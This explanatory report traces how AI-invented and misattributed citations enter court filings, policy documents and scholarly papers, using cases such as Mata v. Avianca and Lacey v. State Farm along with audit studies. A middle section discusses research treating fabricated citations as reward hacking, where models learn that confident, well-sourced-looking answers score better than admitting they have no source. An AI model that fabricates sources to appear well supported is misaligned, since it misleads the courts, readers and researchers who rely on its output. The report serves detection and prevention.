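# How fabricated sources spread through AI-drafted legal, policy and scholarly documents

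## What is a fabricated source, and what path does it travel?

A fabricated citation refers to a work that does not exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury suit against an airline, a New York lawyer's March 2023 filing relied on an appeals decision named "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines". The chatbot ChatGPT had invented the decision and the quotations from it.

ChatGPT and similar tools run on large language models, programs that compose text from patterns in their training data. They can compose a reference the same way, without looking anything up. Lawyers, officials and researchers now draft with these tools, and some of the invented references end up in documents that other people rely on. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) calls *Mata* the first high-profile court case of this kind, and the judge left an unusually full account of it. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination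 Cases*, a running database of court decisions, lists earlier cases from Western Australia and Maine and had reached 1,455 entries by 17 May 2026.

### What happened in *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a metal serving cart. Avianca asked the federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the suit, arguing that it was too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty that gives international air passengers two years to sue. Mata's lawyers needed legal authority for the argument that an airline's bankruptcy suspends the two-year limit.

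In the *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023) reconstructed what the lawyers did next. Steven Schwartz did the research and writing. His firm's research subscription gave limited access to federal cases, so he asked ChatGPT to argue the point and then to supply cases that supported it. Peter LoDuca, a colleague admitted to practise in that court, signed and filed the result without reading any of the cases. Schwartz searched for "Varghese" and could not find it. Castel could not tell whether he searched before the March filing or only before a later one, but either way Schwartz kept quiet about it.

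Two weeks after the filing, Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not locate most of the decisions. The court could not find them either and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca filed excerpts, which ChatGPT had also generated. The first admission that cases were fake came on 25 May. On 22 June Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly and ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. The fine punished both the original mistake and the lawyers' bad faith in standing by the cases after others had questioned them.

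### Fabricated, chimeric and misattributed

"Varghese" is a clear example of a fabricated citation, though parts of it were real. Two of the three judges named on it sit on the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that supposedly decided the case. The docket number belongs to a different case, and so does the location given in the law reports. The opinion is incoherent, starting as a claim over the death of one Varghese and turning into a complaint by another Varghese, whom an airline had bumped from an overbooked flight.

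A chimeric reference is a fabricated citation made mostly from parts of real works. İlter, whose *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) is the source of the term, defines it as a set of individually plausible elements, partly from real publications, that together describe a publication that does not exist. *Mata* also included one. The Supreme Court decided *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, a case on damages for the death of a relative, in 1996, but Mata's lawyers cited a 2008 *Zicherman* from the Eleventh Circuit, at a page where the case reports print a case about the Miccosukee Tribe. In a scholarly survey paper, İlter found a reference with the correct identifier of a real 2023 paper on a method called Self-Refine, but with invented authors and the words "with GPT-4" added to the title. A reader who follows the identifier finds a real paper and may not check further. *Testing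 Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, describes a reference with the right title and venue but entirely wrong authors, all of them prominent in the field.

Naddaf and Quill (2026) examine each part of one AI-generated reference in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, a feature in *Nature*. The reference cites a 2022 article, "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions", that does not exist.

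| Part of the reference | Why it looks right |
|---|---|
| First author, J. L. Schleider | Has published on single-session interventions for teenagers |
| Co-authors, M. R. Abel and J. R. Weisz | Have published with Schleider |
| Title | Shares words with papers these authors did write |
| *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*, volume 18, pages 351–378 | The volume fits the year, and the pages fit the volume |
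| DOI (the article's permanent identifier) | Begins like the journal's other DOIs, but leads to nothing |

It is not yet clear how many fabricated citations borrow this heavily from real works. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classified 66 of 100 fabricated citations from papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, as having no overlap with any real work. İlter, studying survey papers, judged nine of 13 to be chimeric. Both samples are small, and neither study had a second person independently repeat the sorting.

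A misattributed source, unlike a fabricated one, is a real work cited for something it does not say. The invented "Varghese" opinion gives the correct name and citation of a real Supreme Court decision, *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*, but quotes words that are not in it. Checking only that *Tseng* exists would not reveal the error. İlter therefore separates existence checks, which test whether the cited work is real, from support checks, which test whether it supports the claim. Castel found that only one of the real authorities in Mata's March filing supported the point it was cited for, and one other did so in part. According to UNC Law Library, the legal database Lexis plans to label four types of false citation. Two are fabrications: an invented citation, and an invented case name attached to a real but unrelated citation. The other two are misattributions, in which an invented quotation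 or holding is attributed to a real case.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, believe that misattribution is more common in science than citations of nonexistent titles, and harder to detect. In their audit of 111 million references, they could count only the nonexistent titles.

Ordinary citation mistakes can be hard to distinguish from fabricated sources. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, found 16 conference papers that cite a real article on a method called AugMix under a wrong title. They class this as an error in the details because the article is easy to identify. *CiteAudit* (2026) ignores formatting errors but otherwise counts a reference as hallucinated if no authoritative record matches all its essential fields. Read strictly, that rule would include the AugMix references. Two audits of the same papers can therefore report different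 numbers even if both count correctly.

### What a citation does, and who should check it

A citation can settle a legal question because a court must follow binding authority, meaning the rulings of the courts above it. It may also follow persuasive authority from elsewhere. ChatGPT gave Mata's lawyers invented cases of both kinds. "Varghese", presented as an Eleventh Circuit decision, could only have been persuasive authority for a court in Manhattan. "Miller v. United Airlines" was attributed to the Second Circuit, whose rulings do bind that court. The lawyer who presents a document has the duty to check it. Under Rule 11 of the federal civil rules, that lawyer certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, the legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious case for changing it. Castel held that a fake opinion is not "existing law". The opposing lawyer and the judge can also look the case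 up.

Scholars cite to support claims and to give credit, and careers depend partly on that credit. A false reference can make a claim look supported when it isn't and give credit to the wrong people. Zhao and colleagues found that when the names on non-existent references matched real researchers, those researchers had 68.8% more publications than researchers named on comparable genuine references. Xu and colleagues asked 94 researchers who bears the main responsibility for checking references, and 91.5% said authors, 3.2% reviewers and 2.1% publishers.

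A policy document cites evidence for a choice, such as funding a programme or restricting a product. Responsibility for its sources is spread more widely, since a team or an outside consultancy drafts the text, several offices may clear it, and a department publishes it under its own name. Ansari mentions a US government report that needed corrections and a consultancy that had to refund A$98,000, both because of fabricated citations. Policy memos are also harder for outsiders to check, because they have nothing like the citation indexes that Zhao and colleagues used to test scientific references in bulk.

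### The seven stages

The full path consists of generation, drafting, sign-off, review, adoption, indexing and repetition. Few false citations go through every stage. "Varghese" reached review, when Avianca's lawyers looked for it, though legal databases later included its text for a few days, taken from the copy that Castel attached as a warning. Xu and colleagues describe a shorter "pollution pipeline" for research papers, in which "adoption" means an author pasting the reference into a manuscript. "Adoption" is more useful as the name for a later step, when a body with authority issues the text as its own.

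At the generation stage, the tool writes the reference. A tool that could insert references only from database records would prevent most fabrications at this stage, and users tend to assume they already have one. Schwartz thought ChatGPT was "like a super search engine" and, even after Avianca's reply, supposed that it was "finding that case somewhere".

Writers could open the cited work while drafting, but many do not. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 41.5% of respondents admitted to pasting in ready-made reference entries without checking them, and 13 of 75 AI users cited papers that an AI had suggested without reading them. People tend to under-report habits like these, so the real shares may be higher. A failed search does not always stop a writer either. When Schwartz could not find the case, he thought it might be unpublished or hard to access.

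Someone then puts their name on the text. LoDuca read the filing for flow and grammar and otherwise trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years. He might well have discovered the fabrication by trying to look up a single case or by asking Schwartz where the cases came from. A senior co-author or head of unit is in much the same position, because people delegate research so that they don't have to do it themselves.

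Outside reviewers could stop a false citation by searching for each reference, but how hard they look depends on what they stand to gain. Opposing lawyers benefit from finding flaws in the argument, and in *Mata* they found the false citations within two weeks. Journal and conference referees have less reason to search. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Tay points out that referees judge method and argument while copy editors check format, so nobody is responsible for checking that the cited works exist. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 23 of the 30 reviewers said that they do not check references thoroughly. False references are also hard to spot. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), an audit of language-technology conferences, found that most affected papers contain only a few among otherwise proper references, which a referee from outside the specialism is unlikely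 to notice. Three to five experts reviewed each of the 53 NeurIPS papers in Ansari's sample, and false references still remained.

By the time a court, ministry or journal adopts and issues a text, it has been signed and reviewed, and both steps look like evidence that someone checked the sources. Staff could still look up every authority before release. The temptation to skip this is probably greatest with a proposed order, a draft ruling that one party's lawyer writes for the judge to sign. The judge may assume that the lawyer verified the cases and that the other side would have objected to a false one.

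Indexing is mostly automatic. Search engines scan the published text and record what it cites. When Google Scholar cannot match a reference to any document, it may create a citation-only record, an entry for a work known only because other documents cite it. These records are useful for the many real works that are not online, but they also give an invented work its own entry and citation count. An index can avoid this by not creating entries for unmatched references, and Tay believes that two large indexes, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, work this way.

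A fabricated reference gets repeated when a later writer or AI tool copies it from such a record or from an older reference list. Trying to find the cited work would again expose the fabrication, but a reference with a dozen citations looks as if a dozen people have read the work.

### Two senses of "spread"

The "spread" of false citations can mean that a citation survives from one version of a document to the next, or that new documents copy it. The evidence for survival is much stronger than the evidence for copying.

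Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints (papers posted before peer review) with unmatched references through to publication in journals. They estimate that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions. The two versions share authors and subject, so the published reference almost certainly came from the preprint. However, the study's method estimates how far unmatched references exceed their rate from before language models and does not prove any single one false. Naddaf and Quill report that the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac got an alert about a citation in the *International Dental Journal* to a paper under his name that he did not recognise. One of the article's co-authors said that ChatGPT had suggested the reference and that it had slipped in during drafting. The journal corrected it in March 2026, after Cabanac had reported it publicly.

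Copying is harder to show, because two papers that share a false reference may both have got it from the same model. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of references that match no real publication but appear in Google Scholar as cited by other papers, which is consistent with copying but does not prove it. They may also have missed some copying, because they accepted a title as real if several papers cited it consistently. A fabricated title that enough authors had copied would therefore have counted as real.

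Single cases are just as ambiguous. Ansari traced one invented reference in a NeurIPS paper to the first version of an earlier paper, whose authors later removed it, and infers that a model learned the reference from that version. Tay doubts that models pick up such errors in training, because any one of them occurs so rarely. An author might have copied the reference by hand. A wrong title for the AugMix paper did spread, but the paper is real, and Xu and colleagues suspect that the errors all came from the "cite" button on a conference website, which returned the wrong title. They did trace one clear chain in which later papers copied a faulty reference from an earlier one, though again only the details of the reference were wrong. İlter regards the copying of chimeric references as an open question that could be tested, because their odd combinations of title, authors and identifier would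 make them good markers for tracing who copied from whom.

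## How do AI drafting tools invent or alter a source?

A language model that writes a reference without looking up sources produces it like any other text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates how likely every possible token is to come next, given the text so far, and adds one of the likelier ones.

References suit this process because their format is rigid. Suppose someone asks for a paper on a narrow topic in computer science. The surnames come first, and the most likely ones belong to people who often appear in text about that topic. The tool then adds a title made from the topic's usual vocabulary, a conference that publishes such work, and a year. Xu and colleagues give "Vaswani" and "NeurIPS" as typical choices. Each piece fits the ones before it, but nothing in the process requires them all to belong to one real work.

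Models usually combine the parts of a reference correctly when the paper is famous, because the training data repeat that reference so often that the most likely next part is also the correct one. When Xu and colleagues gave models the same requests repeatedly, real titles recurred, especially standard works such as "U-Net" in computer vision, while invented titles mostly changed from run to run. About half of GPT-5's real citations repeated a title it had already given, compared with 4% of its invented ones.

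A model can also get part of a reference right and invent the rest. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,581 references in which a model had named a real paper and given a working identifier. The journal was right in 97.1% of them and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. Typically the first author was right and the model had invented the others, perhaps because so much scholarly text names only the first author and writes "et al." for the rest. Identifiers are even harder to get right, because a string of digits is hard to guess. One model gave the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the database number of an orthodontics paper.

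### Why the model does not leave a blank

Training discourages a model from answering that it has no suitable source to cite. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) summarises an argument by Kalai and colleagues (2025) that standard training and testing reward a confident guess over an admission of ignorance, even when the model has no basis for an answer.

Naboulsi also tested what happens when a user asks for citations, using 900 questions on US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. The experiment compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions of the same models after post-training, which is further training to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Asking for citations raised fabrication sharply in the post-trained models but not in the base models, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage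 points. The increase was not due only to longer answers, because asking for citations raised fabrication by 28.4 points more than asking for an equally long answer did. Under the procedure that Naboulsi had registered in advance, that difference was 12.6 points.

One explanation is that post-training rewards answers that look well sourced, because graders seldom look the sources up. Naboulsi considers this possible but unproven. Another possible explanation is that models trained to follow instructions supply citations when someone asks for them. Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most on the questions where it was most tempting, but it did not. The models were fairly small and had public weights, so the effect may be larger or smaller in commercial tools. Even so, asking a model that cannot search to "add some references" looks risky.

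The risk seems greatest for real but obscure works. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models short questions about little-known papers and artworks, and about invented ones. The models declined to answer more often when the work was invented. The researchers suspect that an obscure paper leaves just enough trace in the training data to prompt a guess.

### How often models invent references from memory

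Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of computer science. Each prompt asked for 10, 20 or 30 references in a fixed format, for a total of 375,440 references. The models returned 331,809 that the researchers' software could read. The software searched for each title in bibliographic databases and on the web, and counted the reference as fabricated if it found no close match. By that test, 50.29% were fabricated. The researchers checked 400 of these by hand and found eight mistakes.

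| Model | Developer | Share fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | 14.23% |
| GLM-4.5 | Zhipu AI | 21.25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 21.84% |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | 23.52% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 41.86% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 45.84% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 50.92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 59.47% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | Baidu | 71.90% |
| UI-TARS 1.5 | ByteDance | 78.64% |
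| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 79.98% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 87.47% |
| Hunyuan A13B | Tencent | 94.93% |

The rate varied almost as much by subject as by model. Averaged over all 13 models, it ranged from 28.80% in computational linguistics to 80.19% in digital libraries. It also rose with the reference's date, from 27.61% for works supposedly published in 2000 to 98.75% for 2025. This rise would be expected if the models were recalling references from memory, because recent papers have had little time to accumulate mentions in the training data.

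These figures do not measure how often fabricated references turn up in real drafting. A prompt for 30 references on operating systems sets a quota but gives no claim to support. The model can fill part of the quota with textbooks and famous papers, but must then find or invent the rest. Someone drafting an argument usually needs one or two sources for a particular sentence. That might be easier, because there is no quota to fill, or harder, because the right source is often obscure. The quota may not matter much, since the models did no better on average when asked for 10 references than for 30. Xu and colleagues describe their rates as a controlled baseline, which seems right. *GhostCite* also asked models for citations, so it cannot show how often they add them unprompted. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) identifies the same limitation in earlier work, where every study had asked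 for citations.

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, came closer to normal use by asking GPT-4o for whole texts. In June 2025 they requested six literature reviews on three mental disorders, each about 2,000 words long with at least 20 citations. The model produced 176 references and fabricated 35 of them, or 19.9%. Another 64 referred to real works but contained errors, most often in the DOI. The fabrication rate was 6% for major depression, 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. Researchers have studied the last two much less. GPT-4o supplied DOIs for 33 of the fabricated references, and 21 of these led to real articles on unrelated subjects, so a working link is weak evidence that a reference is real unless someone reads the page it opens.

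Newer models fabricate references less often when working from memory, but they still do it often. Topaz and colleagues took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models to supply it without web search. Fifty of the removed references were themselves published fabrications, so there was no real original to recover, though a model could still have named a real paper that fitted the passage. The models' fabrication rates ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%. The combined rate for the five models first released in 2026 was 35.3%.

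Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate. It declined to give a reference in 52.1% of its responses and fabricated 21.3% of the references it did give. Most of the other models almost never declined. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate, getting every checked detail of a reference right in 54.6% of its responses, compared with 48.1% for GPT-5.5. When the models fabricated a reference for one of the 50 passages, they generally made up a new one and rarely repeated the false one already in print.

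### What changes when the tool can search

Retrieval gives the model documents to copy from, so titles and authors no longer have to come from memory. The tool turns the request into a search query, receives documents or extracts, and adds them to the text that the model continues. But the search may return the wrong document or nothing useful, and even with the right document, the model may fill in some details from memory or misdescribe what the document says.

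In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested commercial legal research tools that search a database before answering. UNC Law Library cites their finding that such tools hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%. These rates include answers that misstate the law or rely on a real case that does not support them, so they don't measure how often the tools invent cases. The study also tested an earlier generation of products.

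Xu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from search. The average fabrication rate was 54.78% with search and step-by-step reasoning switched on and 52.65% without them. However, they reached all the models through an outside service, and its settings may not have activated the developers' own search tools.

Search tools greatly reduced false references in 2026 tests. Fan and colleagues held three-turn conversations with models on research questions and required a citation for every factual claim. Search reduced the share of claims with a false reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode, and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. Yet 51.6% of GPT-5.2's claims and 29.5% of Opus 4.5's still contained something that the cited source did not support, partly because many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they found.

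Search helped less with legal questions. With search, the share of claims that had a false reference or unsupported content fell from 44.8% to 33.0% for Opus 4.5 but rose from 33.5% to 35.6% for GPT-5.2.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026) found that invented sources were even rarer in its test of biomedical agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Only about 0.7% of the 4,863 identifiers the agents cited did not exist. One model, GLM-5.1, did much worse than the others, and most of the identifiers it invented were clinical trial registration numbers written from memory. Of the citations that did exist, 15.9% did not support the claim they were cited for.

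AI tools can also invent web addresses. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links cited by ten search-enabled models and agents. They counted a link as hallucinated if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had never saved a copy. By that measure, 3% to 13% of links were hallucinated, depending on the system, though some may have been real pages that the archive missed.

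Of the two "deep research" agents, which search repeatedly and then write a long report, Google's invented 13.3% of its links and OpenAI's invented 3.5%. Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent may blend the addresses of several pages it has retrieved, and that OpenAI's may be limited to pages it visited, but they could not inspect either system. Most of the models tested were from 2025 or earlier. In a further experiment, Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a tool for testing their own links, and the share of broken links fell below 1% for all three.

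*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that legal agents built on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with search tools, made at least one error in about 90% of runs. But the benchmark covers Chinese law and counts 27 kinds of error, of which inventing a source is only one. It also uses deliberately difficult questions, including closed-ended ones only if six other models had failed on every attempt. The result is a reason to distrust legal agents on hard problems, but it is weak evidence of how often they invent cases.

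As of late 2026, a recent model asked for a biomedical reference from memory invents one about a third of the time, though the rate varies widely between models. When models can search, the measured rate of invented scholarly sources ranges from under 1% to about 7%, and the more common fault is citing a real source that does not support the claim. None of these tests included models from the second half of 2026, which may well do better.

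### How later drafting corrupts a correct reference

AI tools can also introduce errors into a correct reference when someone asks them to tidy the text. Naddaf and Quill warn that authors in a hurry may have a language model format their reference list without noticing that it has reworded entries, changed DOIs or added works that do not exist. Chris Graf, research-integrity director at the publisher Springer Nature, told them that some authors had documented how errors got in, for example through a translation tool. These accounts show that tools introduce such errors but do not measure how often.

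Better data exist for BibTeX, a plain-text format in which many scientists store references, with separate fields for author, title, year and so on. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 931 real papers in artificial intelligence, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. They gave the models each paper's title and lead author and asked for the BibTeX entry, with web search on. This is easier than finding a source, since the writer already knows which paper to cite and only needs the details.

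The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of entries, which have up to nine fields each, were entirely correct. Some errors were isolated, such as a wrong page number. In other entries, the author, title and venue were all wrong, so the entry no longer described the requested paper. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for highly cited older ones, which suggests the models still relied on memory when they could have searched.

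Rao and Callison-Burch then fetched the official record of each paper from a bibliographic service and had the model revise its entry against that record. This raised the share of fully correct entries to 78.3% and introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields that had been correct. When the model instead had to search, fetch the record and write the entry in a single step, the gains were smaller and it introduced errors into 4.8% of those fields.

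Editing the body of a document carries similar risks. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) lists changes that models make when they rewrite scientific text, including dropping numbers and method names and stating as fact procedures or figures that the original never contained. If a sentence changes in this way but its citation stays the same, a correct reference becomes a misattribution.

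Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how such damage builds up over many edits. They collected real documents from 52 professional fields and wrote pairs of instructions in which the second undoes the first. In one pair, the model splits an organisation's accounts into files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would return the original document, so any difference in content counts as damage. Each test consisted of ten round trips, or 20 edits, and a scoring program for each field compared the result with the original.

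In tests of 19 models by Laban and colleagues, documents lost an average of 50% of their score after 20 edits. Documents edited by the three strongest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, lost about 25%. Weaker models mainly deleted material, while stronger ones mostly kept it but altered it, which is harder for a reader to notice. Longer documents lost more. Those edited by GPT-5.4 ended with a score of 91.4% at about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% at about 10,000. Letting models edit with tools, including by running code, did not help in the basic set-up the researchers tried.

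Laban and colleagues tested demanding tasks that reorganised whole documents, so light editing should do less harm. They did not report references separately, so their results don't show how often citations were corrupted.

*Drift No More?* (2025) reports a milder pattern. In its repeated rewriting tasks, the text moved away from the intended result up to a point and then stabilised, and reminding the model of its goal reduced the drift. In the experiments by Laban and colleagues, the damage also slowed but had not stopped after 100 edits, when GPT-5.4 had fallen below 60%. The disagreement matters less for references, because one wrong digit breaks a DOI and the error remains after the text stops drifting.

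A mistake made at the start of a long conversation can also persist. Fan and colleagues found that 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers, probably because the model bases each answer on the whole conversation, including its own earlier text.

Laban and colleagues found that about 80% of the total damage came from a few very bad edits, in which the score fell by 10 to 30 points or more in a single round trip. In many other rounds, the models returned the document almost intact. Finding no errors in the first few edits is therefore little assurance that the next one will be clean, and references that were correct in an early draft need checking again after the last edit.

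## How do invented cases get past the lawyers who sign a filing?

The lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for the final check of its sources. The signer in *Mata* trusted one colleague. On a bigger team, more people could notice a false citation, but each may assume that someone else has already checked. This happened in *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in Los Angeles, where the lawyers' sworn accounts show the hand-offs day by day. Those accounts are on the public record of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), along with the order penalising the two firms involved.

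### *Lacey v. State Farm*

Jacquelyn Lacey accused State Farm of bad faith in handling an insurance claim. Lawyers from two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented her. State Farm was withholding some internal notes as privileged, that is, as confidential legal communications. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, to deal with such disputes as a special master, someone from outside the court who handles part of a case. On 7 April 2025 he asked both sides for a further brief on whether he should inspect the disputed documents himself.

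The brief was due on 14 April. Trent Copeland, an Ellis George partner and the most senior lawyer on the team, had a trial starting that day and no time to write it. He put together an outline using CoCounsel and Westlaw's AI tool, both made for lawyers, and Google's general-purpose chatbot, Gemini. On 9 April he emailed the outline, with its case citations, to a partner and an associate at K&L Gates. He did not tell them he had used AI, and they did not ask whether he had.

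The associate who wrote the draft had once worked at Ellis George, thought highly of its standards and assumed the outline's citations had already been checked. He did verify the cases he found himself on Westlaw, the legal database. He circulated the draft on 11 April, and both partners commented on it over the weekend. The K&L Gates partner gave what he called high-level comments and did not review the citations.

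On 13 April Copeland approved the revised text and said his firm would finalise and file it. The K&L Gates partner presumed this would include a citation check. Copeland assumed the people drafting the brief had already done one. His firm filed it around noon the next day, with his signature, and nobody had checked the cases from the outline.

K&L Gates's policy blocked its lawyers from using AI tools until they completed training, and neither of the two lawyers had access. The policy did nothing about AI-generated research that arrived by email from another firm.

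State Farm's lawyers had no chance to object either, because both sides filed at the same time and neither could reply. That left only Wilner to catch the errors. He found the brief persuasive, or at least intriguing, and went to Westlaw to read more of the cases. A long quotation attributed to *National Steel Products*, a real decision, was not in the opinion. Another case, *Booth v. Allstate*, did not seem to exist. Shortly after 4 pm he emailed the lawyers about both.

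At about the same time, Ellis George filed a second version to fix some misplaced screenshots, but it still contained both errors. Copeland then sent his colleagues replacements for the two items, and the associate confirmed that the new text was accurate. A third version went in at about 6 pm, with about half a dozen other AI errors still in it. The associate's covering email thanked Wilner and explained that the two references had been "inadvertently included". The K&L Gates partner later said he had been confident that only those two items were wrong, and had attributed the errors to that day's formatting problems.

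The lawyers checked the whole brief only after Wilner ordered them to explain themselves under oath. By his count, about nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. He thought the resubmission was perhaps the worst part, because by then the lawyers knew something was wrong with the research. He struck the briefs, refused Lacey the documents she wanted and ordered the firms to pay $31,100. He fined none of the lawyers individually, calling the affair "a collective debacle". He also wrote that he had almost put the false material into one of his own orders.

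Most of these lawyers read the brief, some more than once, and noticed nothing wrong. One reason may be that the invented material was mostly right about the law. Wilner noted this himself but did not accept it as an excuse. The sentence attributed to *Booth*, that an insurer cannot use privilege to hide evidence of bad faith, is close to what other courts have held. An experienced lawyer who reads for sense will agree with such a sentence and move on, and would have to open the case to find the problem.

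### Signing at the last minute

Many US courts require an outside firm to work with local counsel, a lawyer admitted to practise there. The outside firm may do all the research and send local counsel a finished document.

In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware ruled on a brief from the previous year that contained AI-generated authorities. Law360 reports in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* that the judge found three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, who was local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. Sparing him the fine seems fair. But he had a duty to check the brief and little time to do it, and a firm that sends briefs late will put its next local counsel in the same position.

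A case in Philadelphia had the same division of labour. An online seller, IBSpot.com, hired an outside firm, which engaged local counsel. Both lawyers signed an early motion, and local counsel submitted it with his own electronic filing credentials. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) found that the two lawyers later filed memoranda with several false citations. *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that, in what appears to be the same case, one lawyer had to pay $4,000 over eight fake citations. They came from what the court called one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools".

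Lawyers may trust a well-known tool because of its reputation, as they would a well-regarded colleague. Two of the three tools Copeland used were made for lawyers, and he had recently learned about one of them in a training session at his firm. In *Farris*, which the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, quotes the court's warning that the risk remains even when a tool comes from "trusted legal technology providers".

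Errors can also get through in joint filings, because the other side may look less closely at a document it is helping to file. The patent case *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc* (Choe-Groves) involved a joint brief on what the patent's terms mean. The plaintiff's lawyer himself told the court that his use of AI had introduced multiple errors into the brief.

### When one lawyer does everything

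This kind of failure can happen without hand-offs. Rudy Renfer had practised law for 30 years and worked for the federal prosecutor's office in eastern North Carolina, which also defends the government in civil suits. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a dispute over military drug coverage in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina, he opposed a request to add documents to the record.

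Renfer testified that on 22 December 2025 he found he had saved another document over his draft. He "panicked", had an AI tool rebuild the text and did not check the quotations. His assistant filed it the next day. The judge did not believe his explanation for the rush, since the deadline was still a week away.

All the cases the judge examined were real, but Renfer's brief quoted phrases that did not appear in them and credited them with rulings the courts had never made. It cited page 296 of an opinion that ends on page 295. These are misattributed sources, so checking that each case existed would not have caught the errors. As in *Lacey*, the legal argument was sound. The judge cited that as a reason not to rely on Rule 11's requirement that arguments rest on existing law, and instead used the court's general power to punish abuse of its process.

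In his reply, Fivehouse pointed out the false quotations. Renfer then told the court that the error was "clerical" and that he had filed an unfinished draft by mistake. He did not mention AI. The head of his office's civil division had looked at the filings and decided that Renfer should write this response himself. The office's leaders found his explanation unusual, but the US attorney said he first heard about the AI at the hearing in March 2026, when the judge took Renfer through the errors one at a time. According to news reports that the judge cited, the Justice Department fired Renfer the next day. In May the judge reprimanded him publicly.

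### Corrections that bring in new errors

The third version of the *Lacey* brief fixed only what the reader had complained about. Other lawyers have removed the evidence of fabrication but kept the claims. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over advance payment of legal fees, the defendants reported fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions in a brief of 22 January 2026. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had used AI to revise the brief and had not verified the citations. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that his corrected version removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

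NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) counts 15 fake cases and eight fabricated quotations in three briefs that Oregon lawyers filed over five months in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family fight over a winery. When the fabrications came to light, the lawyers gave no explanation and offered to file a list of errors if the other side sought sanctions. According to Vaquill AI's account of the ruling, they deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law that the cases had supposedly supported, which the court called a coverup.

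In a Michigan appeal, the correction itself brought in new false attributions. The plaintiff had lost a malpractice trial over a hip replacement. Judge Ackerman (2026), in *Barber v. Morawa*, set out what her lawyer filed before and after that verdict:

| Date | Filing | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Motion for a protective order | One invented case |
| February 2025 | Motion for a new trial | Two invented cases |
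| Later, on appeal | Opening brief | One invented case, and most other citations did not support the point made |
| Eight months after the other side objected to that brief | "Notice of Correction" | Invented quotations and holdings attributed to real cases |

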